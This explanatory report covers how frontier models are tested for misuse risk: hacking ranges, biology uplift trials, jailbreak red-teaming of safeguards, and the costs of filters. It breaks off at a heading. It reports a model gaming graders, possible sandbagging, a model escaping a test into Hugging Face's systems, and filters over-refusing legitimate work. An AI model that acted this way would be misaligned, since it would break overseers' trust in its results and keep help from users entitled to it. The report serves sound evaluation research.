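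AISI tested Mythos Preview with two kinds of simulation. In "capture the flag" challenges, the model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level challenges, which no model could solve before April 2025. These challenges test one skill at a time, so AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker must string many steps together. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

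Ten attempts are enough to prove that the model can do the task, but they leave its success rate very uncertain. By a standard statistical method, 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%. An attacker who can easily try again may not care which rate is correct.

The range was also easier to attack than many real targets, because no defenders were watching the network and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI plans to add defences to its ranges, partly because undefended ones will soon be so easy that they won't distinguish between the best models.

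Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed all the public evidence and assessed finding software flaws separately from exploiting them. On Epoch AI's index of about fifteen exploitation benchmarks, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Some commentators had thought the two models were equal, partly because both scored close to the maximum on older benchmarks.

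Another reason for the confusion was that testers had used two versions of Mythos Preview, an early one and the stronger one that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April. Results can differ between versions. AISI's post reported that the model failed to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system, but Epoch AI cites a later AISI result in which the April version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

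The evidence on finding flaws is weaker, because no benchmark was still hard enough to distinguish the best models. Epoch AI instead looked at the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations, which was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The rise may not reflect a leap in ability, because Anthropic had also put up to $100 million in usage credits into the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already scanned, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear, and that the model's advantage probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious.

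Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, raised a related objection. According to R&D World, she complained that Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with its own earlier models but not with the conventional software that companies already use to find flaws, and that it published no false-alarm rate. Without those figures, a regulator can see that the model is better than its predecessor but not how much it adds to the tools attackers and defenders already had.

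### Trials that compare people with and without a model

A controlled trial measures uplift directly. Testers randomly divide people into two groups, give one group the model and the other an alternative such as web search, and set both the same task. Random assignment makes the groups unlikely to differ much in talent, and graders who do not know who used the model cannot favour either group.

The study by Hong and colleagues was the largest laboratory trial of this kind when they published it in February 2026. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on harmless tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use only the internet. The models had none of the filters that normally block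 dangerous conversations.

Of the 77 people with models, 4 completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without. Forecasters had expected success rates of 27% with models and 12% without. There were some signs that the models helped. The model group did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%) and got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that people with models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong answers on the DNA analysis task, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

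The result does not show that a novice could make a virus at home, with or without a model. The organisers supplied the laboratory and the materials, and participants worked on separate tasks without joining them into one project. The result also does not cover the models of late 2026.

A smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory suggested the opposite. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees without laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five who used OpenAI's o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. With groups this small, one different participant could have changed the result, and staff helped people who got stuck. The published totals for the second attempt are also inconsistent. One more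 person in the internet group succeeded, which makes two, but the paper gives three.

Models help novices far more with tasks on a computer than with laboratory work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight biology tests and up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Since the models were of the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, the task probably explains the difference. When a model can solve most of an exam, a novice can gain a great deal just by copying its answers, but copying helps much less with laboratory work. Ten of the participants did all the written and multiple-choice tests, so much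 of the evidence comes from a few people.

Developers' own trials tend to use newer models, more qualified people and written plans. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates 16 hours to write a laboratory plan for producing a known virus. Graders checked each plan for 18 possible errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 errors and wrote significantly better plans than the 6 who had only the internet, but nobody produced a complete plan. Ten people who used Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors, more than the 5.6 in an earlier trial with Opus 4.5. The newer model may have been worse at this, but participants in the earlier trial could spread their 16 hours over an extra day, and results from groups of ten vary a good deal by chance.

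Anthropic has since tried a task that is useful in itself, protecting rice from a hypothetical engineered disease. In June 2026 it paired six biologists with people skilled at using language models. Two of the three teams led by generalists beat all three teams led by specialists in plant disease, according to the system card for Mythos 5. In the card, Anthropic calls this result its strongest single sign that the model could help create new weapons. When it repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists did slightly better, although graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Every team had the model, so the exercise tests whether a model can make up for missing expertise, not how much the model adds. Graders estimated that the June work would have taken 72.5 working days without AI, compared with 16 hours with it, but no team did the task without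 AI.

Gupta and colleagues designed Amazon's trial to measure how much a model helped people write an attack plan from scratch and how much it helped them improve an existing one. Some participants, who had limited scientific training, planned an attack with a search engine on the first day and revised the plan with the model on the second. Others planned once, with or without the model. Expert graders sometimes rated the instructions in model-assisted plans as highly as those of an experienced teacher with a doctorate. Yet the researchers confirmed a material improvement over web search only for radiological weapons, so good instructions may add little if people can find them elsewhere. No group revised its plan without the model, so part of any improvement in the revised plans may have come from the extra day.

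The choice of comparison also depends on what a developer wants to know. Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, which captures everything that AI has added since then. Reflection wanted to know what releasing its own model, Beam, would add. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares novices using Beam with novices using Kimi K3, another company's model, as they wrote a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help. That conclusion has to rest on how far the plans fell short of what the graders required, since a comparison between the two models would show no difference if both helped equally.

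| Trial | People and comparison | Task | Result | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices; models and internet v internet only | Laboratory work | 5.2% v 6.6% completed the core tasks | Ratio of success rates could be 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices; o1 and internet v internet only | Laboratory work | 3 of 5 v 1 of 5 at first attempt | Too few people; staff gave help |
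| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices; models v internet only | Problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate | Interval 2.63 to 6.87; no manual work |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | 12 biologists with the model v 6 with internet only | Written laboratory plan | Significantly better plans, none complete | Small groups; nobody carried out a plan |
| Gupta and colleagues | People with limited scientific training; model v web search | Written attack plans | Confirmed uplift only for radiological weapons | Gain from revision may include extra time |
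| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Novices with Beam v novices with Kimi K3 | Written laboratory plan | No material uplift from either, by the developer's judgement | Few people, one outlier |

Laboratory trials are hard to fit into a model's release schedule. The one by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and companies launched four new frontier models during it. The laboratory work alone lasted eight weeks, twice the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice gives as suitable for most evaluations. One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR, proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quick tests can be trusted. This would work best for models that a company hosts itself, because the company could tighten the safeguards after a worrying result.

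### What a regulator can conclude from an unclear result

Suppose that 160 novices attempt a harmless laboratory task that stands in for a dangerous one. Of the 80 who have the model, 8 succeed. Of the 80 who have only web search, 4 succeed. The success rates are 10% and 5%, a difference of 5 percentage points. The standard error, which indicates how much this difference would typically vary by chance if the testers repeated the trial, is

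√(0.10 × 0.90 / 80 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 80) ≈ 0.041, or 4.1 percentage points.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the result:

5 ± 1.96 × 4.1 ≈ −3 to 13 percentage points.

The data are compatible with a model that has no effect or slightly hinders people, and with one that lets 13 more people in every hundred succeed. A newspaper could correctly report that the model doubled the success rate, and the developer could correctly reply that the trial found no statistically significant effect. A regulator could not tell from either statement whether the model is safe.

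The regulator can still draw a conclusion if it decided beforehand how much uplift would matter. If the limit were 20 percentage points, the trial would be good evidence that the model's uplift is below it. If the limit were 5 points, the trial would not show whether the uplift is above or below it. The model could then be released under a rule that allows release unless someone has shown the model to be dangerous, but not under a rule that requires proof of safety.

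A much larger trial would help. Even if the true rates were exactly 10% and 5%, testers with 80 people in each group would find a significant difference less than a quarter of the time. To find one four times out of five, they would need about 430 people in each group. Testers could also record how far each person gets, as Hong and colleagues did, or choose an easier task, though that task may be less like the dangerous one.

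The same calculation for the core tasks in the trial by Hong and colleagues gives an interval of roughly −9 to 6 percentage points, although it is only approximate with so few successes. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not enable many novices to complete all three tasks under those conditions. It is much weaker evidence about the ratio between the groups' success rates, because the model could have cut the rate by three quarters or multiplied it by 2.6.

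Even a precise uplift figure would not be enough to determine the marginal risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future version of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. They evidently expected other obstacles to limit much of the effect.

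### When testers fail to draw out a model's full ability

Every capability test measures both the model and the skill of the person using it. If testers give the model poor instructions, too few tools or too little computing time, they will underestimate what a more skilful misuser could do with it, a problem researchers call under-elicitation.

The trials with people suggest that novices often use models poorly. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices working with models, so the novices must sometimes have ignored or spoiled good answers. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. More practice might not have helped, since people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), users with some university training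 in biology may gain more than complete novices because they can ask more precise questions and evaluate the answers.

The software around a model can affect test results as much as the person using it. In a test of speeding up a piece of code, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with Anthropic's standard software and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental version. Testers' mistakes can also affect results. While testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a bug that had limited some models to a fifth of the text they could handle at once, and it had to rerun the tests on Opus 4.6. Results also depend on computing time. On AISI's "The Last Ones", Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expects that it would have got further with more.

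A low score may therefore be well below what a model can do. Under the EU's Code of Practice, testers are meant to match the relevant misusers, but this may be difficult because misusers may have months to work and other people will build better tools after the release. On the other hand, if a team of engineers spends weeks tuning a model for one task, the result may exaggerate the danger from a lone criminal who types questions into a chat window. The co-author writing for METR says nobody yet knows whether trials like the one they helped run overestimate or underestimate the real-world effect.

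### When a model behaves differently in a test

A model might also recognise a test and behave differently from how it would with an ordinary user, making it look safer than it is. In a capability evaluation, the main worry is sandbagging, where a model hides from testers an ability it could still use to help a criminal. In a test of safeguards, a model might refuse requests more often than usual.

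To measure dangerous capabilities, testers usually use a version of the model that the developer has trained not to refuse. Anthropic reports that these versions of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks, but it does not think this significantly affected its conclusions. Remnants of safety training could cause this behaviour, so it does not prove that the models had recognised a test. Underperformance is a bigger problem for the measurement than open refusal, because testers can see a refusal and try again but may mistake a weaker answer for inability.

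Models can exploit the way a test works. In two tests of AI research skills, Mythos Preview used shortcuts that Anthropic had not seen before in those tests. In one, it found the data that the grader would use and trained a forecasting model on them. In the other, it moved its calculations outside the part of the program that the testers were timing. Anthropic found the shortcuts by checking the records of each run and excluded the results. This cheating made the model look more capable, but a model that can find the grader's data might also notice signs that it is being tested.

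Testers have reason to suspect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, if a model does well on harmless virology but badly on dangerous tasks of similar difficulty. Mythos 5, a stronger model overall than Mythos Preview, scored lower on a long virology task, 0.77 against 0.81. Anthropic compared the answers and concluded that Mythos 5 wrote more briefly and skipped small steps that earned points under the grading scheme. An outside evaluator with only the two scores could not have told whether the cause was brevity or sandbagging.

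Testers can also make a test resemble ordinary use. Eight weeks of questions from beginners in a laboratory look much like normal work, so a model would be less likely to recognize them as a test than it would a request to plan an attack. But the more harmless the task, the less testers learn about whether the model would help with a weapon.

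## How much do tested safeguards slow a determined misuser?

In the areas developers defend best, getting forbidden help used to take an expert minutes, and safeguards have raised that to hours or days. Elsewhere the delay can still be a few minutes, and the UK's AI Security Institute has found a way around the safeguards of every system it has tested. Capability evaluations do not measure this delay because they are run with the safeguards off.

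### The layers between a model and a misuser

The outermost layer of safeguards controls who gets an account and what the account can do. Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names: Fable, which anyone can use and which has strong safeguards for hacking and biology, and Mythos, which has fewer safeguards and is for approved organisations. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), security and biomedical organisations can apply for Mythos through verification programmes.

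The second layer is trained refusal. The developer trains the model to decline harmful requests, so the model itself has to distinguish them from harmless ones.

Filters, also called classifiers, are separate, usually smaller AI systems that check requests and answers during a conversation and can stop the model from responding. Anthropic sorts hacking requests into four groups. It prohibits work such as writing ransomware. It also aims to block "high-risk dual use", such as breaking into a client's network with permission, because the filter cannot tell whether the client agreed. It allows much of the lower-risk work and intends to allow ordinary debugging. But it deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through.

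The last layer is monitoring, which can detect misuse that isn't apparent from any single message. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. A developer that finds misuse can close the account or retrain the filter. Open-weight models lack most of these layers once someone has downloaded them.

Several imperfect layers can work well together. If refusal stopped 90% of harmful requests and a filter caught 95% of the rest, only 1 in 200 would get through. That figure depends on the two layers failing on different requests, but an attacker looks for a request on which both fail.

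### How red-teamers test the layers

A jailbreak is a technique that gets past a model's safeguards. A task-specific jailbreak gets the model to do one forbidden thing, while a universal jailbreak works for most or all requests of a certain kind, such as hacking. Universal jailbreaks are more dangerous because the attacker does not have to find a new one for each task.

Testers need tasks that the model could complete without safeguards. For Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic chose hacking tasks that two of its older models could usually do. If a red team failed, the likely reason was therefore the safeguards rather than the model's lack of ability.

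Testers can check the filters separately by running an ordinary hacking test with no attempt at evasion. In one such test, Fable 5's filters flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns, which shows that they recognise undisguised hacking. Adversarial tests are harder to pass, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports several.

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
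|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single hacking questions within hours; later, some steps of longer tasks, but no reliable completion |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two task-specific ones |
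| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | Completed 5% of tasks, against 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt one approach; about five more seeking a universal jailbreak | One realistic task and several simpler ones; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | The same filters or very similar ones | About 20 hours on one task | No jailbreak |

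Anthropic expected Fable 5's safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. AISI made substantial progress against them in less time, although it had not finished testing when the model went on sale. AISI also warned against using its times to rank Fable 5 against other models, because its testers had to adapt their methods to long tasks.

Some of the more reassuring results are weaker than they look. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that a bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but according to its system card, the roughly 1,000 hours of public attempts were made on Opus 4.8, an older model with similar but not identical filters. Participants in both bounties also lacked the programming access needed to automate attacks, and they could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked.

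All these tests measured whether the model complied. They do not show how soon monitoring would have detected a real attacker, or whether Anthropic would have closed the account before the attacker did any damage.

### How the effort has changed

The clearest evidence of improvement comes from two tests that AISI ran six months apart on leading systems. Both times, its experts found a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse. The first took 10 minutes and used a weakness that was already public. The second took more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new technique. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

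Developers have focused their safeguards on biological misuse, and safeguards in other areas are weaker. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) puts the time needed for a jailbreak at about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

A more capable model is not automatically harder to trick. AISI compared models' scores on a science test with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition, and the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes the differences in resistance mainly to how much work each developer puts into its defences. Regulators therefore cannot assume that safeguards will improve as models become more capable.

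Safeguards against malicious hacking requests could still be broken in 2026. AISI's experts developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, and it worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. AISI also found universal jailbreaks for the later GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, and OpenAI said it had fixed the specific attacks, according to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*.

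### What 10,000 failed attempts prove

Suppose that every attempt has the same chance p of success and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the next. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with n failures, a tester sets this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

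This is the 95% upper bound. If the true rate were higher, the testers would have seen at least one success more than 95% of the time. After 10,000 failures, the bound is 3/10,000, or 0.03%, which allows up to 30 successes in 100,000 attempts. For the 2,000 failed submissions in the private bounty for Fable 5, the bound is 0.15%, or up to 150 successes in 100,000.

Even these figures are too optimistic, because many testers try similar things and so their attempts are not independent. If 10,000 attempts came from 200 people who each tried 50 variations of one idea, the testers would have tried only about 200 ideas. The bound on the share of ideas that work would then be 3/200, or 1.5%.

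Attackers also learn from failure, so a few skilled people who keep improving one approach can be more dangerous than a much larger group. In the public bounty, about 100,000 attempts produced two successes, both on simpler tasks. At that rate, a team relying on luck would expect to make tens of thousands of attempts before succeeding once. But Trajectory Labs had already developed an approach against an earlier version of the safeguards. It adapted that approach in only five days and got the model to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser.

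Attackers share jailbreaks. The first person to find one may need thousands of attempts, but anyone who reads about it can succeed on the first try until the developer fixes it. How quickly the developer notices and fixes a jailbreak may therefore matter more than how often attacks succeeded before anyone found it.

The bound leaves out monitoring, which helps the developer because attackers risk losing their accounts when they fail. Suppose each attempt has a 0.03% chance of success and the developer closes an account after 20 blocked requests. Each account then has about a 0.6% chance of success before it closes. For an even chance of succeeding, an attacker would need around 2,300 attempts, or about 115 accounts, so the safeguards' effectiveness also depends on how easily a banned user can open a new account. Monitoring helps much less if the attacker already has a working jailbreak from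 someone else.

### What developers do with a finding

A red team normally reports a jailbreak privately to the developer, which reproduces it, retrains the filter on similar examples and tests again. The most public example began days after Fable 5's release, when Amazon researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report and imposed its export controls of 12 June. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

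According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company repaired the safeguards by training a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak had exposed nothing unique to Fable 5, because several weaker models could find the same flaws and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the government withdrew a product over a jailbreak that added almost no risk. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and officials had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was.

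Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It rates a jailbreak from 0 to 4 based on how much ability the attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort an attack would take, and how easily others could find the technique. If the attacker gains nothing beyond existing tools, the rating is 0 regardless of the other factors.

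Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then would have scored highly. The same jailbreak would score 0 now because every security scanner can detect Log4Shell. The scale could help a regulator avoid treating every jailbreak as an emergency, but someone other than the developer would have to check the scores.

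Such a scale might also settle some arguments about what counts as a jailbreak. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have broken its safeguards, but Anthropic denied that this was a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

### The cost to biologists and security workers

Tighter filters also block more legitimate work. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. When a request triggers a filter, the system sends it to a weaker model, at first Opus 4.8, and tells the user. The company said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but users are affected unevenly, and a virologist might trigger the filter far more often than a novelist. According to Silicon Canals, journalists at The Verge and Business Insider found that the filter reacted even to questions with no plausible connection to biological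 weapons.

Filters flag many harmless sessions partly because real misuse is rare. Suppose 100 of a million sessions are malicious, and a filter catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 4% of the others. It would flag 99 malicious sessions and about 40,000 harmless ones. Only about 1 in 400 flagged sessions would be malicious, so a developer that banned every flagged user would mostly ban innocent people. Sending flagged users to a weaker model instead does less harm.

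In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules its biology filter learns from and retrained the filter. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Patients can now ask about laboratory results, and doctors can get more help with clinical work. Anthropic concedes that professional biologists cannot yet use Fable 5 for their research, because the filter still covers virology, toxicology and molecular design.

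Better filters can remove only some of these mistakes, because harmless and harmful work may involve the same steps. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the germ it protects against. Scientists also developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. A filter can screen a request but usually cannot verify who is asking or why.

The filter also hinders legitimate security work. In a test of exploiting flaws in Firefox, Mythos 5 without safeguards produced a working attack in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. The filter therefore withholds a large increase in ability from criminals, but also from a hospital's security team trying to find out which flaws are urgent. The verification programmes are meant to solve this, though they favour organisations that can prove who they are over students and independent researchers.

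Fable 5.1 triggered fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, even though Anthropic widened the safety margin because the newer model was better at hacking. So developers can sometimes reduce the burden on legitimate users without loosening the safeguards, but this takes time, and they have to decide what to do with the model until then.

### Holding back a model because of its filters

Anthropic released Fable 5 with broad filters in June 2026, estimating that waiting for more precise ones would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Most users got the new model immediately, but biologists and security workers mostly got the older one for their specialist work.

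By November, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse filters, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the filters were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause delayed some launches.

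Some coverage, including Johnson's, conflated this pause with a separate decision to delay training the next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the delay was mainly meant to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend.

The pause is good evidence that safeguard tests can affect a release even when they are voluntary, but the outcome depends heavily on the company. OpenAI made GPT-5.5 generally available although AISI had broken its safeguards in six hours and could not verify the repair. Anthropic held models back because its filters fell short of a standard it had set itself, and a less cautious developer could release a model despite the same results.

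### Is red-teaming "security theatre"?

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (2024), Michael Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared public examples of red-teaming and found little agreement about its purpose, who should do it, what they should attack, or what should happen to the results. They considered red-teaming useful, but argued that presenting it as an answer to every risk came close to security theatre, meaning measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much.

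Some recent practice still fits that description. AISI's red-teamers could test GPT-5.5 thoroughly and still not tell the public whether the version on sale was safe. A company can also advertise thousands of failed attacks without making clear that the participants lacked tools a criminal would have, or that they attacked a different model.

But attacks have become much harder, which theatre would not explain. The time AISI's experts needed to get past safeguards against biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours, and Anthropic's automated attacker completed 57% of its tasks on Opus 4.8 but 5% on Fable 5. AISI attributes the progress in biology to extra layers of safeguards and greater efforts to find and quickly repair universal jailbreaks. Nobody has isolated the effect of testing, for example by developing two similar models and red-teaming only one. Still, developers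 cannot repair weaknesses they do not know about, and Anthropic trained Fable 5's hacking filters partly on attacks from its automated red-teamers.

The charge is therefore strongest against a single test before release, and much weaker against repeated rounds of testing and repair. To tell the two apart, a regulator would need to know which version the testers attacked, what access and time they had, what they found, and whether anyone tested the repairs.

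Seven hours of work would not stop a well-funded group, which could pay an expert to do it. It could stop many people who lack the skill or patience, and it gives the developer more chances to notice those who persist. AISI also sees value in delay because, while a dangerous ability remains hard to misuse, defenders can fix software, prepare for attacks and put the same ability to good use. That period ends when criminals can get the ability from a model without such safeguards.

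## Which misuse can testing a model not catch?

Testing cannot catch misuse that looks like ordinary use, because a request doesn't show what the person will do with the answer. Testers also learn little about how safeguards will hold up once people modify a model or run copies outside the developer's control. Such copies can now follow closely behind the most tightly guarded models, as shown by Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, and its successor.

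### The argument that safety is "not a model property"

In March 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil, that companies and regulators were wrong to treat safety as a property of the model. One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email may say only that a project deadline is close and that the details are attached. The danger is in the attachment, which the model that wrote the email has no access to.

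The argument has five steps:

1. Whether a request is misuse often depends on who is asking and what they will do with the answer.
2. The model usually has no access to those facts, and a criminal can hide them.
3. The criminal's request and the honest one therefore look the same, so the model has to treat them alike.
4. If it refuses both, it blocks a great deal of ordinary work, such as marketing. If it answers both, it helps the criminal.
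5. Better training of the model cannot remove this dilemma, so most defences against misuse have to be somewhere else.

A phisher who asks a model for a polite email about a deadline breaks no safeguard, so a red team could attack the safeguards for months without finding anything wrong. The same applies to some disinformation. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research finding that true but misleading posts on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did. A propagandist could ask a model for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context himself. Jailbreaks are a separate problem, which Narayanan and Kapoor think developers may be able to fix.

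McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, point out that safety engineers traditionally judge a system in the setting where people will use it. For a self-driving car, that means particular roads, speed limits and weather. But safety work on frontier models usually considers the model apart from any application.

The dilemma can hurt defenders. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial American models, but they refused to examine some of the malicious code, according to Hall in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. The company used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, instead. Attackers and victims may both need to know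 what a piece of code does, and the American models' safeguards could not distinguish between them.

### Exceptions, and the case of weapons design

Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. Child sexual abuse material is harmful no matter who asks for it, so a model can refuse without knowing anything about the user, and testers can check whether it does. They also make an exception for copyrighted text that a model has memorised.

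Narayanan and Kapoor originally listed intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew that example after a reader objected that the model cannot know whether the person consented. A developer can still block all nudity, which they think is worth doing because it burdens honest users much less than a ban on writing emails would.

This concession turns the argument into a comparison of costs. Let p be the share of requests of some kind that come from misusers, H the harm that refusing one of them would prevent, and B the benefit of answering an honest one. Refusing every request of that kind is worthwhile if

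p × H > (1 − p) × B.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 requests for an email about a deadline comes from a fraudster, who would do $200 of damage with it. Each honest user gains $1. Answering then does about $1.00 of good and $0.20 of harm per request, so the model should answer. Now suppose only 1 in 100,000 requests for a certain step in designing a weapon comes from someone who would use it to cause harm, but the expected damage from that person is $50 million. Each honest researcher gains $100. Answering then does about $100 of good and $500 of harm per request, so the model should refuse, even though nearly everyone asking is honest.

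The figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones well, but they show why the right response does not always depend on who is asking. A complete design for a weapon that could kill thousands has few legitimate uses, and testers can check whether a model withholds it. For weapons design, safety can therefore partly be a property of the model. The argument becomes stronger again as requests become more general, because vaccine makers and weapon makers both need to know how to keep cells alive.

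Narayanan and Kapoor were sceptical even about biological weapons. They wrote that the information was already on the internet, that the hard part was the laboratory work, and that a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be sure of not helping. The first claim looks weaker now that models outscore virologists on practical questions. The trial by Hong and colleagues supports the second, since models from mid-2025 did not help more novices finish the core laboratory tasks. The third was overstated, because Anthropic made Fable 5's biology filter much narrower within months, though not narrow enough for professional biologists.

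*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, argues that some measures work best in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place where people use it, and that a blanket rule for or against either is unhelpful. AI agents strengthen this argument. A model that only drafts an email has no access to the attachment, but an agent that also builds the fake login page and sends the messages has much more evidence of misuse. Testers can check whether the agent stops, though a careful criminal can respond by doing the most revealing step himself.

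### Harm built from innocent requests

Some people can misuse a model without making a suspicious request. A fraudster who wants to pose as a charity can ask for a logo, a thank-you letter and a web page that takes payments. Real charities need all three, so a well-designed model should help each time, and a test that scores one answer at a time would rightly pass it. The fraudster can also send each request to a different company, so that no developer can detect the whole plan through monitoring, and use an open-weight model on his own computer for anything suspicious.

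Testers can catch more of this misuse by giving a red team a goal instead of a list of forbidden questions, and judging what the team puts together. Controlled trials such as the one by Hong and colleagues already judge final results, but with the filters off. A trial on the products as sold could also show whether the safeguards detect the misuse.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect developers to be better at catching misuse after the fact. An analyst reviewing an account may have hundreds of requests to examine, and sometimes the finished scam. Narayanan and Kapoor could not say in 2024 how well this worked because developers published so little about it. This kind of review also requires the developer, or whoever hosts the model, to keep records and look at them.

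### Kimi K3

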